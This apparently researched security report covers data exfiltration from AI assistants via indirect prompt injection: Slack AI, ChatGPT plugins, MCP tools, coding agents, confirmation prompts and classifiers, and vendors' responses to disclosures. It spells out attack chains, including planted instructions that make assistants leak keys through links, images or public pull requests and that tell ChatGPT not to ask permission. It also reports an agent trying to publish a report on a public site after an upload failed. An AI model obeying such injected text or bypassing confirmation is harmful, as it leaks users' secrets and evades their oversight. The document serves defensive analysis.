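Salesforce also owns Slack, where colleagues exchange messages in channels that are either private or public to everyone in the organisation's workspace. Slack AI answers questions by searching the user's private channels and all public ones, including those the user has never joined.

In August 2024 PromptArmor used prompt injection to steal a secret from a private Slack channel. According to its report, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there. When a developer asks Slack AI for an API key that they saved in a private channel, the search retrieves both the key and the attacker's instructions. Slack AI then shows an error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

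The answer cited the developer's private channel but not the attacker's message, which also didn't appear on the first page of search results. The attacker needed an account in the workspace. But on 14 August Slack AI began reading uploaded files, so an outsider might only need to get an employee to upload a PDF with hidden text. PromptArmor thought this would very likely work but had finished testing before the change.

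PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that any member can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior". This did not address the attack, because the stolen key came from a private channel. The demonstration video may partly explain Slack's reply, since Slack said the information requested in it was in a public channel.

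PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said the flaw could let someone with an account in the same workspace "phish users for certain data" under very limited circumstances, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. It did not explain what the patch changed. A domain allowlist would have removed the attacker's link, but people use Slack to share links to all kinds of sites, so each workspace would have needed its own list, as Salesforce's customers now have.

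### Link previews

The attack on Slack AI required the user to click a link. An assistant that posts ordinary messages in Slack can leak data without a click, because Slack opens links in messages to fetch a title and picture for a preview. Slack and Discord call this feature "unfurling". Willison (2024) drew attention to the risk in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, published the day after PromptArmor's disclosure, and credited Rehberger.

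The request goes out before the user has read the reply. Even a strict Content Security Policy on the agent vendor's website has no effect here because the messaging service makes the request.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* tested this with OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through apps such as Telegram. With the default Telegram settings, a preview sent the test data to PromptArmor's server. After PromptArmor set `linkPreview` to `false` in OpenClaw's configuration file, the data no longer arrived.

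Slack leaves it to bot developers to turn off link previews by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false` when posting a message. Because these settings apply to each message separately, a developer who forgets them in one part of a program leaves that part exposed. With previews off, users lose only the titles and thumbnails, but data can still leak if they click the link.

PromptArmor also set up a public website where people can test a combination of agent and app. The site records which preview services visit and what data they send, and visitors can report which agent was responsible or that no preview appeared. These reports come from volunteers, so they can identify risky combinations but can't show how common the problem is. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let developers turn off previews for a particular chat or channel, which would protect conversations with an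 agent and leave previews on elsewhere.

### Vetting an entry

Vetting even the 22 domains in Noma's copy of the Salesforce policy takes a lot of work. Current ownership is the easiest thing to check. Registration records usually give an expiry date, so a simple script could have warned Salesforce before `my-salesforce-cms.com` lapsed. Twelve of the entries appear to belong to Slack, and four of those, judging by names such as `slack-imgs-gov-dev.com`, served test versions for government or military customers. Companies easily forget domains like these. Vetting a wildcard entry means checking every subdomain, including any that the owner once pointed at a rented cloud service and then abandoned, because a stranger may be able to claim them.

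Amazon won't let `amazonaws.com` expire, so checking who owns it reveals little. The reviewer instead has to find out whether a stranger can open an account on the domain and see incoming requests. The same applies to Cloudinary, which is also on the list and hosts images for other businesses. Some of Salesforce's own domains may need this check too, because customers build public websites on its platform.

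Redirects matter most for links, because redaction checks only the address in the answer, so a link to an open redirect on a trusted site would stay in. Salesforce has a separate setting that limits where its own pages may send users, but it doesn't control redirects on other companies' sites. The reviewer also has to look for services that fetch outside addresses themselves, as a Teams service did in EchoLeak, and services that accept uploads into anyone's account, as Anthropic's API did in the Cowork attack.

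A domain that passes all of these checks can become unsafe later if its owner sells it, lets it lapse or adds a feature that stores what visitors send, and the product might not show any change. Trusted URLs has two small features that help with upkeep. Administrators can deactivate an entry without deleting it, see whether anything breaks, and restore it if necessary. They can also use an entry's optional description to record who asked for the domain and why, so that a successor can tell when nobody needs it any more.

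## Plugins and connectors: asking the user to confirm

Plugins, connectors and apps are vendors' names for add-ons that let an assistant use outside services, such as a mail account or a project tracker. They also let it send data in ways that rules about images and links don't cover. Suppose Dana connects her mail account so that her assistant can answer routine messages, and a hidden instruction in one of them tells it to email her door code to a stranger. If the assistant follows the instruction, the answer Dana reads contains no image or link. The assistant contacts only her own mail provider, which she has authorised, and the provider delivers the message.

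Blocking the assistant from sending mail would remove the reason for connecting a mail account. Most vendors therefore allow such actions but make the user approve some of them first. The protection this gives depends on who decides which actions need approval and what the user sees when asked to approve one.

### The Zapier demonstration

Rehberger first noticed the problem in 2023 with a ChatGPT plugin from the travel company Expedia. ChatGPT was reading a web page for him, and text on the page made it start a flight search he hadn't asked for. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* calls this Cross Plugin Request Forgery and describes ChatGPT as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority.

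An unwanted flight search does little damage, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with access to private data. He chose Zapier, which can read a user's mail, files and Slack messages. The attack went as follows:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page with WebPilot, a plugin that reads pages.
2. Instructions on the page make ChatGPT call Zapier and fetch the user's latest email.
3. ChatGPT summarises the email in 20 words and adds the summary to an address on the attacker's server.
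4. ChatGPT has WebPilot open that address, and the attacker reads the summary in the server's log.

On 19 May, Rehberger published a demonstration of data theft through ChatGPT plugins. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration of this he had seen. When publishing it, Rehberger asked OpenAI, "Why no human in the loop?" (quoted in Thacker, 2023).

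ChatGPT sometimes asked for permission on its own, so Rehberger's instructions told it not to. Relying on the model to ask offers little protection because injected text can stop it from asking, so the application has to ask regardless of what the model writes.

Zapier quickly added a step that required the user to confirm the request while logged in to Zapier. The login matters because injected instructions can make ChatGPT open any link in the conversation. If the confirmation were a link that worked for anyone, ChatGPT could open it and approve its own request.

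Asking users to confirm requests made plugins less convenient. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif describes going to Zapier's website to approve each request and says it makes the experience worse. He was building a plugin and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground.

### OpenAI's rule for plugins

Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for all plugins at once. He proposed that one plugin should not be able to call another by default. He also proposed that ChatGPT should show the user which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send, perhaps letting the user edit the data first.

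OpenAI instead made plugin developers responsible for asking users to confirm. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's guidance said that the store would reject any plugin that did not make users confirm before it took an action. Rehberger found that 51 of the store's 445 approved plugins used OAuth, the standard way for a user to grant one service access to an account on another. He sampled a few of those 51, found more plugins that a web page could hijack, and concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its rule.

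One of them, Chat with Code, worked with GitHub accounts. Rehberger's test page made it switch all of a user's private repositories to public, which leaks every file in them without the assistant sending data to anyone. He had contacted OpenAI about the general problem at least four times, with little response, and some plugin developers never answered his emails.

Then a Reddit user who had the Chat with Code plugin switched on reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue without being asked, apparently by accident. The story reached the front page of Hacker News. OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later for failing to ask for confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, but left other vulnerable plugins available.

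The rule also had a gap that better enforcement would not have closed, because it applied only to plugins that take actions. In the Zapier attack, ChatGPT read an email and then opened a web page. Neither step changes anything, so a rule requiring confirmation only before changes might not have applied. Embrace The Red points out more generally that once ChatGPT has retrieved private data, it has several ways to send it on.

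### The "consequential" flag

Custom GPTs can call outside services through what OpenAI calls actions. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a flag, `x-openai-isConsequential`, that the GPT's builder can set for each operation:

- If the flag is true, ChatGPT must ask the user every time and does not offer an "always allow" button.
- If the flag is false, ChatGPT offers the button, so the user can approve once and never see the question again.
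- If the builder leaves the flag out, ChatGPT treats every GET operation as false and everything else as true.

OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. The default for GET operations is risky because a GET request can carry data out, as in the image leaks. For example, an action that looks up a customer by name sends the name. If the user has clicked "always allow", the service receives whatever the model puts in that field, and the user isn't asked again.

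The builder controls the flag, and builders dislike confirmation prompts because they interrupt users. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one builder reports that setting the flag to false disabled confirmation even for a POST request, which submits data. Another calls this a game changer. A builder may also be the attacker, as Rehberger was when he built a GPT that collected personal details. The flag lets honest builders protect their users from injected instructions, but it does little against a dishonest builder.

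Microsoft adopted the same flag for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It advises setting the flag to true for any action with side effects in the outside system. Microsoft also lets the plugin's developer customise the text of the confirmation prompt, so the developer influences both what the user reads and how often the prompt appears.

### How ChatGPT asks now

ChatGPT now connects to services such as Gmail and Slack through apps. (OpenAI has reused the word "plugin" for a package that can contain several apps.) In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users gained a choice of when apps ask for permission, and administrators gained control of the defaults for their workspaces. The choice had three levels at that time. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now lists four:

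| Setting | What ChatGPT may do in the app without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Anything that OpenAI's system treats as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Every action the app supports |

ChatGPT uses the "Allow low-risk actions" setting unless the user, the workspace or the app has a different one. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, message, comment or invitation, editing or deleting a file, changing sharing settings, buying something, and sharing health or identity details. ChatGPT may ask the user about these actions or refuse to take them. The list covers most of the ways a connected app could leak Dana's door code, so under the default setting ChatGPT should at least ask before emailing it to a stranger.

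When ChatGPT asks for confirmation, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once, allow future low-risk actions as well or, in some cases, choose "Always allow". OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. "Allow all actions" is available only for individual apps or accounts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

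ChatGPT uses labels that developers put on each tool to help decide when to ask the user to confirm. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* asks developers to label a tool as read-only if it can't change anything, as destructive if its effects are hard to reverse, and as "open-world" if it reaches the public internet or other open-ended outside parties. The open-world label applies even to a tool that only reads, such as web search, which covers the gap in the old GET default. Because a developer could mislabel a tool, OpenAI requires correct labels when a developer submits an app and can reject the app for wrong ones. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers to assume that injected instructions will reach their servers, and to require a person's confirmation for anything irreversible.

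ChatGPT can also run a task automatically when an event occurs, such as a new Gmail message. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, if an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Without that pause, a stranger could use one email to start the task and give the assistant instructions while nobody was watching. The task can still read data and take low-risk actions before it pauses.

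For financial transactions, such as trading shares, OpenAI requires a design similar to Zapier's from 2023. The financial company must run the confirmation step itself, and the user must confirm each transaction separately, even if they have saved a permission in ChatGPT.

### What the Model Context Protocol recommends

OpenAI's apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools. An MCP server offers tools, such as "search email" or "create a file", and the assistant's application is the client that calls them. One client can work with servers from many companies.

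The July 2026 edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Showing the inputs matters most for preventing leaks. Dana learns little from a prompt asking whether the assistant may use "send email", because she connected her mail for that purpose. If the prompt shows an unknown recipient and the text "4471", she has a fair chance of noticing the theft.

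These points are all advice, because the specification states them with "should", which in technical standards allows exceptions, and reserves "must" for requirements. The Model Context Protocol (2025) overview sets a stricter principle, that users must understand and consent to all data access and operations. But the protocol defines messages between programs, so it can't make an application show a dialog or make the user understand one.

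The labels that OpenAI asks developers for come from MCP, where they are called annotations. If a server supplies none, the most cautious defaults apply, which assume that its tools change things, may do so destructively and reach the outside world. A dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports that many servers ship without annotations, that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and that most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as enough evidence that it can be trusted. No client at that time showed annotations in its approval prompts. Installation is weak evidence because a server can change later. Willison notes that some clients show a tool's description at first but don't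 tell the user if the server changes it.

### Gemini's dialog and Outlook's draft

Google decides which of Gemini's actions need the user's approval, but describes them only as "certain actions". In its example, a user asks Gemini to delete everything in the calendar for a Saturday, and Gemini finds three events, displays the details of each and asks for confirmation. This confirmation is useful because the user can judge the specific events instead of a general request to change the calendar. Miggo's attack created an event instead of deleting one, and Gemini showed no such dialog.

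Copilot in Outlook only writes drafts, which the user has to send, so there is no need to decide which messages require approval. The user sees the recipient and the full text in the ordinary email window, with no separate dialog to dismiss. Microsoft acknowledges that relying on the user's consent makes a product less convenient but considers it very effective against data exfiltration. Limiting Copilot to drafts is practical only for people who want help with writing. A user who wants an agent to deal with fifty messages overnight gains little from fifty drafts, and Microsoft relaxed the rule in Copilot Cowork, which sent messages to the user without asking for approval.

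| Product | Who decides which actions need approval | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPTs | The builder, through a flag on each operation | A request to run the action, sometimes with "always allow" |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins | The developer, through the same flag | A prompt whose text the developer can customise |
| ChatGPT Apps | OpenAI's risk rules, the developer's labels, and the user's or administrator's settings | A card with the app and proposed action |
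| Other MCP clients | The maker of the client | Up to the client; the specification recommends the tool's inputs |
| Gemini | Google | In Google's example, the items the action would affect |
| Copilot in Outlook | Nobody, since the user sends every message | The whole draft |

### Leaks between the prompts

A confirmation prompt prevents a leak only if it appears before the data leaves. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asked the user before it submitted a form, but in February 2025 Rehberger showed that a web page could collect data without any submission. The page's code sent the text to his server as Operator typed it, before any confirmation prompt would have appeared. To stop this, Operator would have had to ask before typing private information into an unfamiliar site.

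In other cases the user might well see a prompt and have no reason to refuse. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on assistants connected to GitHub through its MCP server. A stranger posted an issue in a user's public repository with instructions for the assistant. When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it read the user's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request in the public one. Anybody could read the pull request, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive the data.

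Coding assistants routinely create pull requests, so a confirmation prompt that named only the action would look normal to the user. To notice a leak, the user would have to read the proposed text and remember that this repository was public. The annotations don't help much either, because the tool's label is the same whether it writes to a public or a private repository.

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, is similarly exposed because customers can write in tickets that employees read. In June 2025 Cato Networks demonstrated an attack in which an outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee had an assistant process it through Atlassian's MCP server. Support staff use such assistants to reply to tickets, and this one used the employee's permissions to collect internal data and write it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

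These attacks depend more on a combination of tools or permissions than on any single one. As the Model Context Protocol blog puts it, a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. One remedy it discusses is for the client to track what the assistant has read during a session. The client could treat the session as tainted once the assistant has read outside text and require approval for more of what follows, or it could block tools that reach the outside world once the assistant has read private data. A client that applied the approval rule strictly would ask about nearly everything at a support desk, where staff read outside text all day. In March 2026, there were five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running into gaps in their own products.

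Researchers have also studied ways to mislead the person who approves an action. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns administrators of "misleading widget UIs that could encourage unsafe user actions".

### How often people say yes

Even an accurate and well-timed prompt is useful only if people read it. The best figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, which by default used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and it used the term "approval fatigue" for users no longer paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

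A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

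The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the early figure may matter more. Five out of six dangerous commands got through even before the testers had seen many prompts, so asking less often would not have been enough to make them careful.

The test may exaggerate the problem. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Shell commands are also hard to read, and an ordinary user may find it easier to judge an email to an unknown address. Anthropic, which sells the alternative to these prompts, designed the comparison. Still, even if the true figure for real projects were three times as high as the 13.6% measured, most dangerous commands would get through.

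Users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Around 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

ChatGPT users have similar complaints. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes using ChatGPT to keep a list of work up to date in the note-taking service Notion. ChatGPT asked before every update, and the user approved every time. The post suggests that ChatGPT ask only before destructive actions, or allow a batch of updates for half an hour.

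Anthropic found that users consider plans more carefully than permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections were presumably about the plan's quality, not safety, but they show that the same users will read and refuse something if it matters to their work. Gemini's list of calendar events and Outlook's draft are more like a plan than a permission prompt.

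### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic responded by no longer asking the user about most actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks each proposed action that fixed rules don't already settle. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as a preview on 24 March, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week.

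The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. It does not read web pages, files or other tool results, so an attacker who plants instructions there can't influence it directly. If a hidden instruction makes Claude upload a password file, the classifier sees an upload the user never asked for. A separate check scans that content for injections and warns Claude about them.

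The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Whether a code upload is a leak depends on where it goes, so Anthropic also has the classifier look up whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted. A user in the GitHub case would have needed this information. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one such leak at the company, with no attacker involved. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site instead.

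Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Session length did not affect the classifier's performance.

Auto mode is still a probabilistic defence. In a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate should be lower in ordinary use because the test attacks were designed to find weaknesses, but an attacker who studies the classifier would look for them too.

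Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weaker evidence for auto mode's classifier than it seems, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the classifier had almost none left to stop. In the same tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with its own automatic reviewer, a version that OpenAI has since replaced.

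Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to confirm actions. Since the classifier should never approve sending code to an outside destination, a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

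## Reports that vendors declined to fix

Vendors have sometimes closed a researcher's report of a leak without promising a fix, leaving users to deal with the problem. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) suggests that vendors handle these reports so differently because flaws in AI products are hard to classify and repair. The flaws often come from a model's unpredictable behaviour and fall outside the threats that software companies usually plan for.

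| Product and leak | Vendor's answer | Stated reason | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's iPhone app, image | "Informational", by December 2024 | No practical impact | A partial change within about two days of publication |
| Cursor, web request | Known issue, 30 June 2025 | Users should connect only servers that read trusted content | Similar advice in late 2025 |
| Gemini, link | "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", 9 October 2025 | Not severe enough | Google described a check on where links come from |
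| Copilot Chat in VS Code, image | Not a vulnerability, 4 November 2025 | Non-default steps, warnings and the user's trust in the workspace | Microsoft passed the report to its engineers; Checkmarx records no fix |
| Google Antigravity, image and page fetch | Known issue, no reward, November 2025 | Google already knew and was working on fixes | The image leak still worked in June 2026 |

### "No practical impact"

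Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X. In December 2024, Rehberger showed in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that Grok loaded images from any server in X's iPhone app but not on the website. xAI at first could not reproduce the leak. A few weeks later his demonstration stopped working, but he found a workaround, and three volunteers used it to leak their own data on the first try. xAI told him that the flaw had no practical impact and closed all his reports.

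The impact was limited because Grok could not yet read private messages. But xAI had recently added the user's name, X handle and country to the system prompt, so an injected image could always leak at least those and the user's internet address. Rehberger suggested that an attacker could post an image with hidden instructions on X, make it go viral and collect these details from everyone who asked Grok about it.

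A day or two after he published, xAI stopped Grok from putting the chat history or username in the first image address. But Grok still loaded outside images, and the separate iPhone app that xAI released in January 2025 had the original flaw. In 2023, OpenAI had also declined to fix ChatGPT's image leak before changing its mind.

xAI was also slow to respond to a different leak in 2026. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that researchers from Adversa told xAI about it on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and the researchers tried again on 4 and 10 August. The attack, which used encrypted instructions, still worked when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August. Adversa could not steal data from Gemini's public chat this way, because programs that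 Gemini runs there cannot contact outside websites.

### The user has to click

Checkmarx reported the Gemini link leak on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later. Google labelled it "Infeasible", but the reason it gave was that the leak was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Tracking a security bug commits product teams to monitoring and escalation, and Google's bounty programme covers only flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data.

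Google has a reasonable case. People need links in answers, and any website or email can contain a deceptive one. If a bad link in Gemini's answer always counted as a security flaw, Google would have to treat much of the web's phishing problem as a bug in Gemini. Checkmarx concedes that the attack is not unique to AI agents and calls Google's response acceptable, provided that Google warns users about the risk they now have to manage.

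When Gemini writes a link after reading Dana's mail, the address can already contain the door code 4471, and one click sends it to the attacker. A stranger who emails her an ordinary phishing link writes the address without knowing the code, so Dana would still have to type it into the page, which gives her a second chance to notice the fraud. The usual advice to look carefully at a page before entering anything doesn't help with Gemini's link, because the attacker has the code before the page appears. Dana also has less reason to suspect a link in an answer she asked for.

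Requiring a click reduces the number of victims. If one person in fifty clicked, an email to 500 employees would produce ten leaks instead of several hundred. That justifies a lower severity rating, but ten leaks may still be enough for an attacker. Other vendors, including Slack and GitLab, have fixed one-click leaks, and so has Microsoft in Copilot.

Google had also partly fixed the problem in Colab, which sends most clicks through a page that asks the user to confirm the destination. Its later provenance check for Gemini goes further and rejects addresses to which the model has added private data. So a fix was feasible, though it blocks some legitimate links.

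### The user accepted the risk

Checkmarx reported to Microsoft that an image in Copilot Chat had sent an access key, which no longer worked, from the developer's files to an outside server without a click. VS Code requested the image even though it never appeared in the chat. GitHub had confirmed a fix for a leak through images in the same extension in June 2024, so either that fix missed a case or a later change reopened the route.

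Microsoft received the report on 15 October 2025, wrote on 28 October that its engineers were still working on it, and closed it on 4 November. It said it closed the report because the attack needed multiple non-default actions by the user, did not work reliably in every environment, and came with warnings. It also cited Workspace Trust, the VS Code feature that asks whether the user trusts the contents of a folder, and said that people review and trust the code they choose to run.

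Checkmarx's written account doesn't list the settings it changed, so outsiders can't easily judge the point about non-default actions. The argument from trust is weaker. Checkmarx notes that the attack only requires the assistant to read an online resource the attacker controls, such as an article, and a developer who trusts a colleague's folder hasn't judged an article that Copilot opens later. NDevTK's *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026), writing about Google's coding tools, reports that the chat does not load until the user trusts the workspace, so people who want the assistant there have to accept, whatever they think of the files.

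In its letter, Microsoft also refers to its severity scale for AI flaws, which it introduced so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss impact in the same terms (Microsoft, 2023). On that scale, Microsoft rates an injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data with no user interaction. The refusal therefore depends on treating the earlier steps, such as changing settings and trusting a folder, as part of the attack. That is defensible for an unusual setting but much harder to defend for trusting a folder, which developers do routinely.

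In the "rotten apple" demonstration, Cursor read a Jira ticket and leaked an access key. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* explains that a stranger could write such a ticket because many companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets. Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025, and Cursor replied three days later that it was a known issue. It advised users to review each MCP server before installing it, to connect only servers that read trusted content, and to list sensitive files in `.cursorignore`, which tells Cursor not to access them. Zenity published the exchange on 1 August, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability* (2025).

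Reviewing the server would not have helped much, because a genuine Jira server delivers hostile tickets along with legitimate ones. To follow the advice strictly, a developer would have to disconnect every source that strangers can write to, including most issue trackers and mailboxes. Willison calls cutting off untrusted content "pretty difficult".

The ignore file is also weak protection, and Zenity recommends it only as a best-effort measure. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the project's settings blocked the file reader from opening a file of passwords, but Gemini then printed the file with a terminal command.

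The leak depended on auto-run mode, in which Cursor acts without asking for approval. When Zenity repeated the attack on cloud credentials with auto-run off, Cursor prepared the request but did not send it. Zenity says developers commonly turn auto-run on because approving every call is exhausting, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. Cursor's position had changed little by late 2025, when its documentation still told developers to verify each server's source and check what data it could reach, according to *Rogue MCP servers can take over Cursor's built-in browser*.

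Google relied on a warning about data exfiltration that users saw when they first opened Antigravity. Antigravity then showed them recommended settings that let the agent decide when to ask for review. PromptArmor's attack worked with those settings. PromptArmor considers it "extremely implausible" that users will check every action, because Antigravity is designed to run several agents at once in the background.

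Users also could not have known about some of the risks they were supposedly accepting. Antigravity's default list of sites its browser may visit included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* shows Gemini following instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, so a developer could review every visible line of a file and miss them.

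### The injection itself is not a bug

Google's bounty programme for AI products excludes prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The exclusion is reasonable up to a point, because nobody can yet prevent every injection, and one that only changes how Gemini talks does little harm. Google does pay when the consequences are serious. FeedBagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* gives the example of an injection that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. By that standard, the Antigravity leaks should have qualified, since they sent passwords and code to an attacker's server.

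Google excluded the Antigravity leaks because it already knew about them. It had built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, another coding tool, and released it in November 2025. Rehberger had reported the same leaks to Windsurf that May. Google began to list the flaws publicly only after researchers started reporting them, and Rehberger guesses that the release caught its security team off guard.

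In its list, which Willison quotes in a forum comment on Brian Lovin's website, Google wrote that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement", and that an attacker can make it leak data in web addresses. Google added that it was working on fixes. But p1njc70r, the researcher who reported the image leak, said Google had flagged it as intended behaviour.

A broad list of known issues can also hide flaws that the vendor has not looked at. deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reported that special tags in Antigravity's system prompt made it easier for injected text to trigger tools. Google answered that this was expected or already known, and pointed to an entry about image leaks, a different problem. PromptArmor didn't report its attack because Google had said it knew of the risk. PromptArmor had also found three other ways to leak data, none of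 which needed the browser.

Google has since accepted some Antigravity reports. On 6 January 2026, Pillar Security reported a flaw that let an attacker run code even in Secure Mode, the stricter setting. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. By March, Google was using its known-issues page to invite reports of commands that ran without approval after the user had turned automatic execution off, NDevTK notes. Google thus takes responsibility when a protection it offers fails, but this doesn't help people who keep the default settings. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes an attack that still worked in June. It leaked a key through an image in Antigravity's chat after the user approved what the agent described as a harmless debugging step.

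### A fix would break the product

This argument is strongest for coding agents, because stopping them from reading files, running commands and opening web pages would prevent leaks but make them useless. But outside images are rarely essential to a programmer's chat, and Google had already removed them from Gemini's answers. It also fixed a zero-click image leak, reported by SC Media as GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for searching company data.

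Google has also fixed a coding tool quickly. In Gemini CLI, which runs in a terminal, a malicious file could make the agent send out secrets without showing the command. The security company Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June 2025, and Google released a fix on 25 July, according to SC Media.

Smaller companies have also removed the image leak from coding assistants without breaking them. VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* describes a similar VS Code extension whose developers patched the leak. CodeGPT, another extension, had the same flaw, but its makers never replied to the emails and Discord messages VerSprite sent on 21 August 2025, and the version they released six days later still leaked. Silence is worse for users than a refusal, because they don't even learn that the vendor has decided to leave the risk with them.

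Antigravity had no approval step for MCP tools, so an injection could use any tool the developer had connected. Rehberger suggests running read-only tools automatically and asking for approval before running the rest, though he warns that read-only tools can leak data too. He calls the fixes for Antigravity "relatively simple". That is fair for images and for adding an approval step, but deciding when to ask involves a harder compromise.

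### Who should carry the risk

Checkmarx says that agent vendors generally treat unsafe behaviour of this kind as a risk the user accepts. That is more reasonable when the user can see the danger and do something about it. The developer could not see the image request in Copilot Chat and had no reason to expect webhook.site on Antigravity's list. Microsoft could change the first and Google the second for every customer at once.

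Cursor has a better argument about connected services. It can't tell whether a company's Jira accepts tickets from the public, whereas the company's administrators can find out. They can also limit the damage from a stolen key by giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, as Willison recommends. But Cursor decides whether auto-run covers web requests to unfamiliar addresses, and it could ask for approval of those even when the user has allowed everything else.

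The people whose data leaks may not have accepted the risk. A developer can click past Antigravity's warning and expose a database password that protects thousands of customers' records. In Dana's case, the door code protects everyone in the office, and her colleagues never saw the link.

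## The mitigations compared: what each blocks, costs and lets through

Vendors that fixed a leak used one or more of seven kinds of fix. Gemini combines four: it removes external images, checks links against Safe Browsing, checks where each address came from, and asks the user before some actions. The table covers each kind separately.

| Fix | Vendors using it | Channels covered | Who or what decides | Legitimate use lost | How it has failed |
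|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No external images | Google (Gemini), GitHub (Copilot Chat) | Images | The display code, by one rule for all images | Photographs, charts and badges | Gemini's browsing tool sent data out without an image |
| Domain allowlist | Microsoft, Salesforce, Superhuman, GitLab, OpenAI (Codex) | Images; also links at Salesforce and GitLab, and network traffic in Codex | The vendor or an administrator | Anything from an unlisted site | A form on a listed Google domain collected Superhuman users' email |
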